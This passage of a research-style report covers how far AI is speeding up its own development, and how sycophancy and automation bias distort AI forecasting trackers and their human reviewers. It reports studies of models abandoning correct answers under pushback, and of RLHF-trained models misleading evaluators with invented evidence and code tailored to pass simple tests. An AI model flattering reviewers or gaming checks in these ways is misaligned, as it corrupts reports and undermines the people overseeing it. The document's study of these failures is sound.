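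METR then ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. The 80% figure is the least certain of these, because progress can speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI, for example, notes that the acceleration it found in 2024 roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. Nearly all of METR's comparison period comes after that change, so a slow starting point doesn't explain the result.

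If AI's additional help caused 80% of the acceleration, it made progress only about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. The rate rose from 1 to 1.9, and 80% of that 0.9 increase is 0.72. Without the additional help, the rate would have been 1.18, and 1.9 / 1.18 is about 1.6. AI was already helping researchers during the comparison period. If it made them 20% faster then, its total effect by October was a speedup of about 1.9 times.

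METR's findings support the index's figure of 0% for full autonomy. Globaia reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers described "signs of life". The index's 26% figure for AI-led work is harder to compare with an estimate of speed. If the work Claude now leads used to take 26% of staff time and now takes none, and nothing else changed, the staff would get through the same work 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. If Claude also helped them do the rest 1.4 times as fast, the total speedup would be about 1.9 times. But a much lower index could produce the same total if Claude's help with the rest were more effective.

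Outsiders can compare the acceleration with public test scores, but it is harder for them to check METR's conclusion that it saw no bottleneck likely to prevent further acceleration, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz notes. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the full case is stronger than the public one. That may be so, but METR also warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them.

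### METR's reviews of the company's risk reports

Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it argues that its models' ability to automate R&D does not yet create a serious danger of catastrophe. METR (2026) reviewed the February report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and agreed with its conclusion but not its argument. The report relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing reply as negative.

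METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. Evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests, persuaded it. METR also objected that the report overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI could do all of the research, which is roughly what METR later found in the autumn. Outsiders had little chance of making these criticisms because, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report depends substantially on unpublished evidence.

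In its August report, according to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic stated that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast. It was less confident in this than before, because its most concrete tests were becoming too easy to measure further gains. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, concluding in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

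Anthropic's estimate of "not yet twice as fast" and METR's of "about twice" differ less than they seem to. Anthropic compared its research with what it would be without AI, while METR compared recent progress with an earlier period. By the calculation above, AI's total effect could easily be just under or just over a factor of two, and neither method is precise enough to determine which.

Anthropic's interests also differ between documents, so readers can't assume its estimates always lean the same way. In a risk report, a low estimate of AI's contribution supports the conclusion that the danger is small. The index appeared in the same month as an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling for slower AI development, and a high estimate makes that call more urgent. These differing interests don't show that Anthropic adjusted a number.

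### Staff estimates of their own speed-up

Surveys of people are an alternative to Claude's ratings, but their estimates vary widely. *How AI is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, a web page summarising an earlier survey, reports that staff put their productivity gain at 50%, up from 20% a year before. A later system card reported a median twofold speed-up and a mean above threefold among heavy users, according to a thread quoted in *wunan's shortform* on the forum LessWrong. In March 2026, vibecodehq reports, 130 employees gave a median estimate of about four times as much output with Anthropic's best model. These surveys asked different people about different tools, so the figures don't form a clean trend.

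An average of individual speed-ups can also exaggerate the effect on a team. Suppose two people have equal workloads, and AI makes one five times as fast and does nothing for the other. Their average speed-up is 3, but work that took them a total of 2 units of time now takes 1.2, so the team's speed-up is only about 1.7. This problem is especially likely when a survey's mean is well above its median, as in the system card.

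The best-known evidence that people misjudge how much AI speeds them up is a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI than without it.

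The tools in that trial are now far out of date, so the slowdown is not a good basis for estimating how AI affects programmers today. The error in people's impressions is more likely to persist, since it concerns their sense of time. But its size may have changed, so dividing Anthropic's survey results by 1.5 would not be a reliable correction. Still, the trial shows that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI made them faster or slower on work they have just finished.

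Records of output don't rely on people's memories, but they can mislead in other ways. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the company's eightfold rise in code per engineer "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Writing code is also only part of research, which includes choosing questions, waiting for experiments and discussing results.

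According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a literal fourfold gain would leave the company as well off as if its technical staff had no AI but worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. The essay describes this as very unlikely. By a rough calculation from the index, even if the 26% of work that Claude leads no longer took any staff time, people would have to do the other 74% about three times as fast to reach a fourfold gain.

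## Models that bend towards their reviewer

People who check a tracker's ratings and forecasts can also distort them with their comments. Sycophancy is the tendency to shift an answer towards what the listener seems to believe or want, without new evidence. The direction of the shift depends on the listener, so a sycophantic tracker may give a sceptical reviewer a low forecast of AI progress and an enthusiastic reviewer a high one, and both will feel that their views have been confirmed.

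### How training on approval rewards agreement

Companies train assistants partly on human approval. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters tend to pick answers that agree with the user, the reward model gives those answers higher scores, and the language model learns to agree with users.

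Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed this process mathematically. In their idealised version, training changes the probability of each answer according to its reward *r*:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(*βr*)

Here *β* measures how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time, and agreement earns enough extra reward to double the factor e^(*βr*). The odds of agreement then double from 1:4 to 1:2, and the model agrees 33% of the time. If the factor quadruples instead, it agrees 50% of the time. A model that never agreed with the false belief before this step still wouldn't afterwards, so the step can amplify sycophancy but can't create it.

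Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that raters have a modest preference for answers that match the user's views. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's training data on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful. A statistical model using these labels correctly predicted 71.3% of the raters' choices. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Being more truthful also made an answer more likely to win.

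The reward model used to train Claude 2 had a similar weakness. On a set of 266 misconceptions, it scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a plain correction 95% of the time. The comparison favored the persuasive answers, because each was the best of 4,096 attempts and the corrections gave no explanation. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the persuasive answers, but they still scored lower 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

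### The early experiments

Sharma and colleagues also tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Each assistant commented on a maths solution, an argument or a poem, first without knowing the user's opinion of it and then after the user claimed to like it, to dislike it or to have written it. Comments on the same text generally became more positive when users said they liked it or had written it, and more negative when they said they disliked it.

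In another test, the user replied to the assistant's answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The assistants often apologised for correct answers and sometimes replaced them with wrong ones, even when they had reported high confidence. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. A wrong answer suggested by the user lowered accuracy by up to 27%, even when the user added "but I'm really not sure".

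Training on approval can also make a model more convincing without making it more accurate, as Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program, and the researchers checked their verdicts against the truth. Correctness barely changed with training, but approval rose, and people accepted many more of the wrong answers.

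| Task | What the training rewarded | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Predicted approval of answers to such questions | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Predicted approval of chatbots in general | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

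After training, the first model backed its wrong answers with more convincing evidence, some of it invented. The second wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the simple tests that reviewers tended to write. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models misled people far less often, so the imperfect reward probably caused the misleading behavior.

This differs slightly from sycophancy, because the reviewers had not expressed a view for the model to agree with. It matters for trackers, since a reviewer may approve a forecast mainly because its reasons are well written. But both models had only seven billion parameters and are now old, so the percentages are no guide to current systems.

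### Approval is only part of the cause

Newer evidence suggests that much sycophancy arises before models are trained on preferences. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, gave three open model families three tests of sycophancy after each stage of training. Models trained only on example answers already scored at least 92% as high as they did after the next stage, preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

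Approval could still play an indirect role. If older assistants wrote some of the example answers, a new model could inherit their sycophancy, much as Gemini inherited doubts about the date from the model that wrote its examples.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, offer a partial explanation for the conflicting evidence. They tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions and found two behaviours with different origins. Even models without any assistant training moved towards an answer that someone endorsed in the question, but they mostly kept their correct answers when the user merely objected afterwards. Models began giving in to such objections once they had been trained on example answers. When users objected, released models dropped about half or more of the correct answers they had held least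 firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly.

Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found that models without assistant training gave up correct answers even more often than the finished versions. The difference may come from the objections, which in Yang and colleagues' study escalated to include justifications and citations. Both studies used small open models, so the origin of sycophancy in commercial models remains uncertain.

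### Current models under pushback

The most extensive recent test is *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026), by a researcher at Google. It covered five Gemini models, from 3.5 Flash-Lite to 4.0 Argon. In one task, a model judged whether a change to a program met each of several requirements, then judged again after a user complained without naming a specific failure. The models reversed 12.2% (744 of 6,074) of their correct judgments that a requirement had been met.

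A tracker's output is often a probability, so the changes in confidence are even more relevant than the reversals. The complaint lowered the models' confidence by about the same amount whether or not the program met the requirement, and the strongest models lost more confidence where it did. The complaint therefore made the models less sure without indicating which parts were faulty.

The table shows how often mistaken criticism made each model abandon correct work. The second figure in each cell is the result when the model wrote down its claims and its confidence in them before reading the criticism.

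| Model | Program requirements | Reports and calculations | Difficult exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 28.4% → 0% | 93.3% → 6.7% | 70.2% → 14.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22.6% → 0.2% | 100% → 33.3% | 66.2% → 22.5% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 13.2% → 0% | 53.3% → 13.3% | 35.0% → 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.7% → 0% | 26.7% → 0% | 20.0% → 6.2% |
| Gemini 4.0 Argon | 8.9% → 0% | 0% → 6.7% | 7.5% → 6.2% |

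Newer models did much better, and the newest rarely abandoned correct work. The figures for reports come from only 15 sound drafts per model, so the difference between 0% and 6.7% is one draft.

Scientific reviews can shift as well. *When AI reviews science* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI referee criticised papers and then received a confident rebuttal with no new evidence. Its scores rose by 0.53 points on average, increasing for 81% of the papers and falling for none. They rose as much for rejected papers as for the best accepted ones. A rebuttal that fails to answer a criticism should, if anything, make the criticism look stronger. A tracker that rates AI papers could inflate its ratings in the same way if a developer disputes them.

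### When should 40% become 25%?

Suppose a tracker gives a 40% chance that an AI system will pass a certain test by June. A reviewer replies that this seems too high, without giving a reason, and the tracker lowers its forecast to 25%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how informative the objection would have to be:

new odds = old odds × *P*(objection | event happens) / *P*(objection | event does not happen)

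The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. A probability of 40% means odds of 0.40/0.60, or 2/3, and 25% means odds of 0.25/0.75, or 1/3, so the likelihood ratio must be 0.5. This means the reviewer must be twice as likely to object when the event won't happen as when it will.

A reviewer who objected to 80% of such forecasts when the event didn't happen, and to 40% when it did, would meet this standard. If the reviewer objects to every forecast, or to a random 30% of them, the ratio is 1 (1/1 or 0.3/0.3) and the tracker should stay at 40%. Repeating the objection adds no information either, but a tracker that halved its odds each time would fall to 14% after the second objection and 8% after the third.

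Even an objection from a reviewer with a good record may add nothing if the tracker already has the information behind it. If both have read the same METR report and it is the reviewer's only reason for doubt, lowering the forecast would count the report twice.

Now suppose an enthusiastic reviewer objects that the original 40% is too low. If the tracker doubles its odds, its forecast becomes 57%. The two reviewers may then cite 25% and 57% as the tracker's independent view, although their own objections caused the entire difference. If the true chance is 40%, these shifts worsen the expected Brier score by only about 0.02 and 0.03, so it could take many forecasts to notice the problem.

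A tracker can also confirm a reviewer's view without reporting anything false. It might list delays and failed tests for a sceptic, and new records for an enthusiast. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) argues that selecting evidence in this way can "manufacture certainty where there should be doubt".

### The nearest evidence on forecasts

No published study seems to have tested sycophancy in forecasts of AI progress. The closest is *BASIL* by Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), which measured changes in stated probabilities. Its three tasks were to forecast how a negotiation or other conversation would end, to judge whether an action was moral, and to judge whether a culture would accept it. Each model gave a probability with no opinion in the prompt, then with a named person's opinion, and then with the user's own.

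The researchers measured the shift towards the user's opinion in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. If they used natural logarithms, the move from 40% to 25% is a shift of 0.69. Across the three tasks, the average shift was 0.15 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.40 for GPT-4o mini and 1.16 for the very small Llama 3.2 1B. These shifts would lower a 40% forecast to about 36%, 31% and 17%. The shift in the example is therefore larger than the average for the two commercial models, but smaller than the average for Llama.

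Much of the shift may not be specific to the user. For GPT-4o mini, another person's opinion alone accounted for 0.32 of the 0.40 shift. The models are also small or old. They received the opinion together with the question, whereas a reviewer usually objects after seeing a forecast.

Atwell and colleagues also used Bayes' rule to calculate what each model should have concluded from its other stated probabilities. Sycophancy generally increased the error when a model had already overreacted to the evidence. It usually reduced the error when the model had underreacted, because the user's opinion happened to push the model in the right direction. A forecast that becomes more accurate after a reviewer's comment is therefore weak evidence that the tracker weighed the comment well.

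### Deference to a reviewer who knows more

A tracker should sometimes change its forecast because a reviewer has new evidence, such as knowing that the developer has postponed a release. Even an unexplained objection can be informative if the reviewer has often been right when the tracker was wrong. The size of the change should match the information in the comment.

Current models take account of who makes a claim. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave two GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 factual questions along with a claim supporting a wrong answer. The models followed the claim more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user, and did so more often as the source's stated accuracy rose. When the user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their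 answer sided with the source more often than with the user.

These findings suggest that sycophancy is partly a failure to weigh evidence, and not only an attempt to please. In a further test, the models were told that either the user or only a private grader would see their answer. They followed the user's false belief about as often in both cases. Telling a tracker that the reviewer won't see its forecast is therefore unlikely to help much if the reviewer's opinion is still in the prompt.

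Models also weigh claims crudely. In the multiple-choice tests by Yao and colleagues, a user who insisted on an answer generally shifted the models' answers more than a professor who stated one, although insistence adds no evidence. Mentioning an option without endorsing it had at least half the effect of the professor's statement. If forecasts work similarly, a reviewer who asks "Why not 25%?" could pull a tracker towards 25% without meaning to.

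### The risk of overcorrection

Making a model resist flattery can also make it resist good objections. Shapira and colleagues measured how often models adopted a suggested answer that differed from their own, in a set where half the suggestions were right. Opus 5 adopted 21% of suggestions from users and 27% from credible sources, while Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Opus 5 therefore looks much less sycophantic, but it also deferred much less to credible sources. Instructions to be less sycophantic likewise reduced deference to both users and credible sources.

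Bui found this trade-off when prompting Gemini models to stand firm. With stronger wording, the models rejected more mistaken hints but also more valid ones.

A tracker that resists objections too strongly could keep outdated beliefs. A reviewer may be telling it about a new system, and Gemini has already dismissed real systems as speculative even after finding them through search. A low rate of changed answers can't show whether a tracker has good judgment or just resists all correction, so researchers need to test it with valid objections as well as empty ones.

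### What reduces the effect

The most promising remedy is to have the model record its reasoning before it receives any criticism. In Bui's method, the model lists its main claims, how confident it is in each and what it has checked. It then investigates specific criticism, but if the criticism is vague, it keeps the claims it is confident about and asks for details. The method reduced reversals in the program task from 12.2% to 0.02%.

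That task is a fairly easy test of the method, because every complaint was empty. The reports are a better test, since some of the criticism was valid. Without the method, the models spoiled 41 of 75 sound drafts in response to mistaken criticism. With it, they spoiled nine, and they still fixed 23 of 25 flawed drafts, compared with 24 without it. The timing matters, since they still spoiled 34 sound drafts when they wrote the same record after reading the criticism. The method can backfire when the first answer is a poor guess. On some financial questions, smaller models kept their wrong calculations after a helpful hint.

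A tracker could similarly save its probability, main reasons and sources before a reviewer comments. Publishing the forecasts from before and after the review, with the reason for any change, would show readers how much the reviewer changed the forecast.

Reviewers can also phrase their comments as questions. The UK's AI Security Institute gave GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same content as questions, statements and expressions of belief. Sycophancy was close to zero when the user asked a question. A reviewer who asks "What evidence would lower this forecast?" will therefore probably get a less sycophantic answer than one who says "This forecast is too high."

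Training can help, but sometimes less than it first appears to. Atwell and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B on its own answers that best followed Bayes' rule. Before training, the model shifted further towards an opinion when it was the user's own than when it was another person's. Training cut this difference from 1.16 to 0.12. However, the shift towards another person's opinion rose from about zero to 0.66, so the total shift towards the user's opinion was still 0.78. Most of the apparent improvement came from the model shifting towards other people's opinions as well.

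A direct test on AI progress would be fairly simple. Researchers could ask a tracker the same questions in separate conversations, adding either no comment, an unexplained "too high", an unexplained "too low" or a relevant new fact. The gap between its answers after the two unexplained objections would measure sycophancy, and its response to the fact would show whether it still updates on good evidence. Researchers could measure the sycophancy without waiting to see which forecasts came true.

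## Human review: what it catches and what it lets through

Even a tracker that isn't swayed by a reviewer's opinions needs someone to find its mistakes. People working with a model usually do better than people alone, but often worse than the model alone. Reviewers also struggle to catch errors that match their own beliefs.

### Forecasting with a good or a bad assistant

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024) reports the closest experiment to a person reviewing a tracker's forecast. In November 2023, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues asked 991 people six questions about figures for the end of that year, including how many AI papers would appear on the preprint site arXiv in December.

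Each person had one of three assistants and, after a first message, could use it as much or as little as they liked. Two ran on GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model. The researchers told one to reason like a superforecaster and the other to ignore base rates and be overconfident. The control group had an older, weaker model that gave no forecasts.

The bad assistant's own forecasts were much worse. When asked directly, it overestimated the number of AI papers by 322%, while the good one underestimated it by 55%. Yet the people who used the bad assistant did about as well overall as those who used the good one. The table gives errors in units of the control group's standard deviation.

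| Assistant | Average error, all questions | Average error without the Bitcoin question | Error of the group's median forecast, without the Bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Bad | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Weak, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.15 |

The overall comparison is distorted by one question about Bitcoin's "hash rate", a measure of the network's computing power. Many people seem to have given the price of a Bitcoin instead. Users of the bad assistant typically gave far higher numbers, which happened to be closer to the truth. Without that question, the good assistant's users did better than the bad assistant's users, who still had errors 29% smaller than the control group's. Schoenegger and colleagues ran the analysis without that question only after seeing the results.

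The result doesn't show that people filtered out the bad advice. Any rough figure from a strong model may have kept them from guessing wildly, and discussing a forecast may help even when the advice is poor. The experiment also had no group without an assistant, so it can't show that either assistant was better than none.

The last column is more worrying for anyone who relies on several reviewers. The bad assistant made individuals more accurate but made their median forecast almost twice as inaccurate as the control group's. Many of people's errors cancel out when they guess separately, but not when one assistant pushes them all in the same direction. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) cites other research in which AI advice also helped individuals but harmed the crowd.

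### When a person makes the result worse

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI scored about 0.23 standard deviations lower than the better of the two alone (Hedges' *g*, 95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). Working together improved results where people were better than the AI and worsened them where the AI was better.

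Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) found a similar pattern in an update covering 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI scored 0.53 higher than people alone, but 0.35 lower (0.18 to 0.52) than the better of people alone and AI alone. The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments also tested the AI by itself. It may also slightly exaggerate the loss, because the combination is compared with the higher of two scores, and in a small experiment the higher score is often partly luck.

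AI agents found the papers for the update, read them and extracted the numbers, so the update was itself produced by a kind of AI tracker. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage and had a model from another family check more. They acknowledge that different models may make the same mistakes.

Results differed greatly between tasks, but these averages suggest that review will change as trackers improve. A reviewer who forecasts worse than the tracker may make its forecasts less accurate by adjusting them. Results were better when people and AI did different parts of a task, although Vaccaro and colleagues didn't test whether dividing the work was the cause.

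### Automation bias in checking AI text

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes as commission (following wrong advice) and omission (missing a problem the machine didn't flag). For a reviewer, approving a false test score is an error of commission, and failing to notice that the report leaves out a major new model is an error of omission. Omissions are harder to study. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), an experiment with military cadets and the general public, could measure only how often people followed wrong advice.

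The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when correcting took extra work or when they viewed AI more favourably.

Experts may be less susceptible to automation bias. In the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine studies found this bias and four didn't. All four had experts doing tasks from their own field, while many of the nine used online workers who had little reason to check carefully.

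Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied the task closest to checking a tracker's report, which was judging whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. On the 280 sentences where the checker was unsure, however, a majority vote of people was right 71.3% of the time and the checker 60.5%. Using the people's verdicts for those sentences and the checker's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

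The researchers then gave people different parts of the checker's work. Search results and quotations from web pages raised individuals' accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 71.3% to 79.3% when the checker was right, and didn't reduce it when the checker was wrong. Adding the checker's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the checker was right, but made people significantly less accurate when it was wrong. Overall accuracy reached 91.3% when people saw the quotations alone and the doubtful sentences were decided by majority vote.

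This is one of the few experiments in which people and AI together did better than either alone, but nobody reviewed the verdicts the checker was confident about. The checker's accuracy figures imply that it made about 236 mistakes, 125 of them in those confident verdicts. These unreviewed mistakes account for about three quarters of those that remained at the end.

The benefit also faded with practice. In a later round, individuals' unaided accuracy had risen to 82.7%, and the quotations no longer helped. Showing the checker's full output, including its verdict and confidence, now made people less accurate overall.

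### Superforecasters plus AI

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* states the company's position as "Superforecasters plus AI, not one or the other". The company uses AI to write questions and reports but always involves people in its work for clients. It says language models haven't matched its superforecasters in that work, "although it's a small sample". Good Judgment is also building its own AI tools, so it has a commercial interest in combining AI with superforecasters.

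There is a good mathematical argument for combining them. If two forecasters answer the same questions and someone averages their probabilities, the Brier score of the average is

(*B*₁ + *B*₂)/2 − *D*/4

where *B*₁ and *B*₂ are their own scores and *D* is the average squared difference between their forecasts. If they are equally accurate, the average beats both whenever they disagree. ForecastBench suggests that the best AI systems and superforecasters are about equal, which favours the company's position. But the gain may be small. If their forecasts typically differ by 10 percentage points, *D* is 0.01 and the score improves by only 0.0025.

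When one forecaster is much better than the other, averaging their forecasts usually gives worse results than using the better forecaster's alone. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, had people and language models forecast real events on the betting site Polymarket. People without AI had a Brier score of 0.147 and the models averaged 0.055 (lower is better). Given those scores, the average of two such forecasters would beat the better one only if their forecasts typically differed by more than 43 percentage points.

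Ming's main interest was in people who worked with a model. Afterwards, Ming sorted them by how they had used it.

| How people worked | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used the model to check a prior guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 0.038 |

People who used the model to confirm a guess did worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time, while those who reasoned with it came close to the market's 0.035. The 42 people with AI averaged about 0.136, slightly better than people without it and far worse than the models alone.

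The best group's results are encouraging, but it had only nine people. Participants worked in teams of three, so those nine could have come from as few as three teams. The results also don't cover superforecasters, who might use AI better than volunteers recruited by flyer.

Other results are mixed. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes a tournament on predicting the success of new ventures, in which averaging the best human's predictions with the best model's did not beat the model alone. By contrast, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that combining an AI system's forecasts with the market consensus beat the consensus alone. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Abels and Lenaerts in which mixed groups of people and models beat groups of only people or only models.

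A direct test would give the same questions at the same time to superforecasters, AI systems, and the two working together. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch reports inviting AI companies to such a contest between superforecasters and AI, but none had accepted. Good Judgment's position is therefore plausible but untested.

### Invented references at NeurIPS

Expert review can also miss errors that a simple search would expose. In January 2026, the AI-detection company GPTZero reported on 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Its report, *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues), lists 100 references that appear to be invented. Some combine parts of real papers, and others contain obvious placeholders, such as an author called "Firstname Lastname". According to *Compound Deception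 in Elite Peer Review* (2026), three to five experts had reviewed each paper.

GPTZero's page gives the number of affected papers as both 51 and 53, the larger being 1.1% of those scanned. The NeurIPS board replied that a wrong reference doesn't necessarily invalidate a paper (quoted in Goldman, 2026, *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*). An author might, for example, have asked a language model to format an incomplete reference to a real work. That is a fair point about the papers' findings, but readers still can't trace the claim to its source.

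GPTZero sells the tool that found the references, but independent evidence suggests its count is, if anything, too low. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) estimates that about one in twenty NeurIPS 2025 papers has at least two references that are probably invented. It counts references that cite nonexistent works or list substantially wrong authors, and excludes ordinary slips such as a wrong year.

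Automatic counts can also be far too high. In January 2026, İlter reported that 17.0% of the references in 50 survey papers on language models could not be traced. In November, İlter corrected the share of invented references to 0.14%, or 13 of 9,012, in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026). The original program had garbled references when reading the PDF files and had extracted none from 16 of the papers. İlter discovered this only after a reader asked how the figures fitted together.

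The corrected figure may be slightly too low. İlter compared authors only for references the first check had failed to confirm, so a real title with invented authors could have passed. But the correction doesn't undermine the NeurIPS list, because people at GPTZero checked every flagged reference by hand.

The list from the NeurIPS case includes only the invented references that got through review, so it doesn't show what share reviewers catch. The conference had told reviewers to flag invented references, but many probably never looked the references up, and having five reviewers instead of one doesn't help if none of them does.

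### Error laundering, worked through

Error laundering happens when an error gains credibility because a person approved it without correcting it. A tracker might wrongly report that no AI system can do a certain task, and a reviewer who holds the same outdated belief might approve the report. Readers then treat the claim as checked. Another tracker may later retrieve the report and cite it as human confirmation of a claim it would already have made.

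Suppose a tracker produces 100 claims. Twelve are visibly wrong, and another eight are wrong but match what the reviewer believes. The reviewer removes 80% of the visible errors and 10% of the shared ones.

| Claims | Before review | Removed | After review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible errors | 12 | 9.6 | 2.4 |
| Shared errors | 8 | 0.8 | 7.2 |
| Correct claims | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Total | 100 | 10.4 | 89.6 |

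The 9.6 remaining errors are 10.7% of the claims, so review has roughly halved the error rate. But shared errors now make up three quarters of all errors, up from 40%.

If the shared errors all underrate AI and the visible ones are evenly divided, the report had 14 errors that underrated AI and six that overrated it before review, and has 8.4 and 1.2 after it. The ratio has risen from about 2:1 to 7:1, but the net bias is still about 8%, because the surplus of errors that underrate AI was 8 in 100 claims before review and is 7.2 in 89.6 after it. A reader who forms an overall impression from the report will be misled in the same direction by about as much as before.

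Readers will probably also trust the report more after review. If they expect 20% of an unreviewed report to be wrong, they are right about this one. Review lowers its error rate to nearly 11%, but readers who then expect only 3% underestimate the rate by nearly eight points.

The evidence that a human signature increases trust is indirect. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) describes experiments in which people rated identical academic texts more highly when they believed a person had written them. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), 13 AI models showed the same preference more strongly than people did, so a tracker might also give too much weight to pages with a human author's name. But the second paper's experiment concerned literary style, and neither paper tested whether readers believe factual claims more readily after a human review.

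A second reviewer helps much more if they don't share the first reviewer's mistaken belief. One with the same beliefs and catch rates would reduce the errors from 9.6 to about 7, and 93% of the remaining errors would be shared ones. A reviewer who doesn't hold the mistaken belief and catches 80% of all errors would leave about two.

The example favors reviewers by assuming they never remove a correct claim. A reviewer with outdated beliefs about AI might delete a true report of a new record. A sycophantic tracker could make this worse by matching its claims to the reviewer's mistaken beliefs before the review begins.

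### What the remedies cost

The times in this table are based on an assumed pace of about 15 sentences an hour, which is how fast people in Jain and colleagues' experiment checked difficult sentences with quotations in front of them.

| Remedy | Can it catch shared errors? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate before seeing the tracker's answer | Rarely | A full judgment on every claim |
| Check claims against sources | Yes, if the source is right | About seven hours per 100 claims |
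| Hide the reviewer's view from the tracker | No | The tracker may miss what the reviewer knows |
| Check a random sample | Yes, if checked against sources | About two hours for 30 claims, with the rest unchecked |
| Log and score forecasts | Yes | Months of waiting and many questions |

*Trusting the Tool* cites experiments in which people relied less on wrong advice if they had to make their own decision before seeing it. Ming's results suggest that guessing first isn't enough, because the people who used AI to check their own guesses did worst. A fixed rule for handling disagreements with the AI may help.

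Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, tested one such rule. A person and an AI system decide separately, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. If people are right with probability *h*, the AI with probability *m*, and their errors are independent, the result is right with probability

*hm* + *h*²(1 − *m*) + *hm*(1 − *h*)

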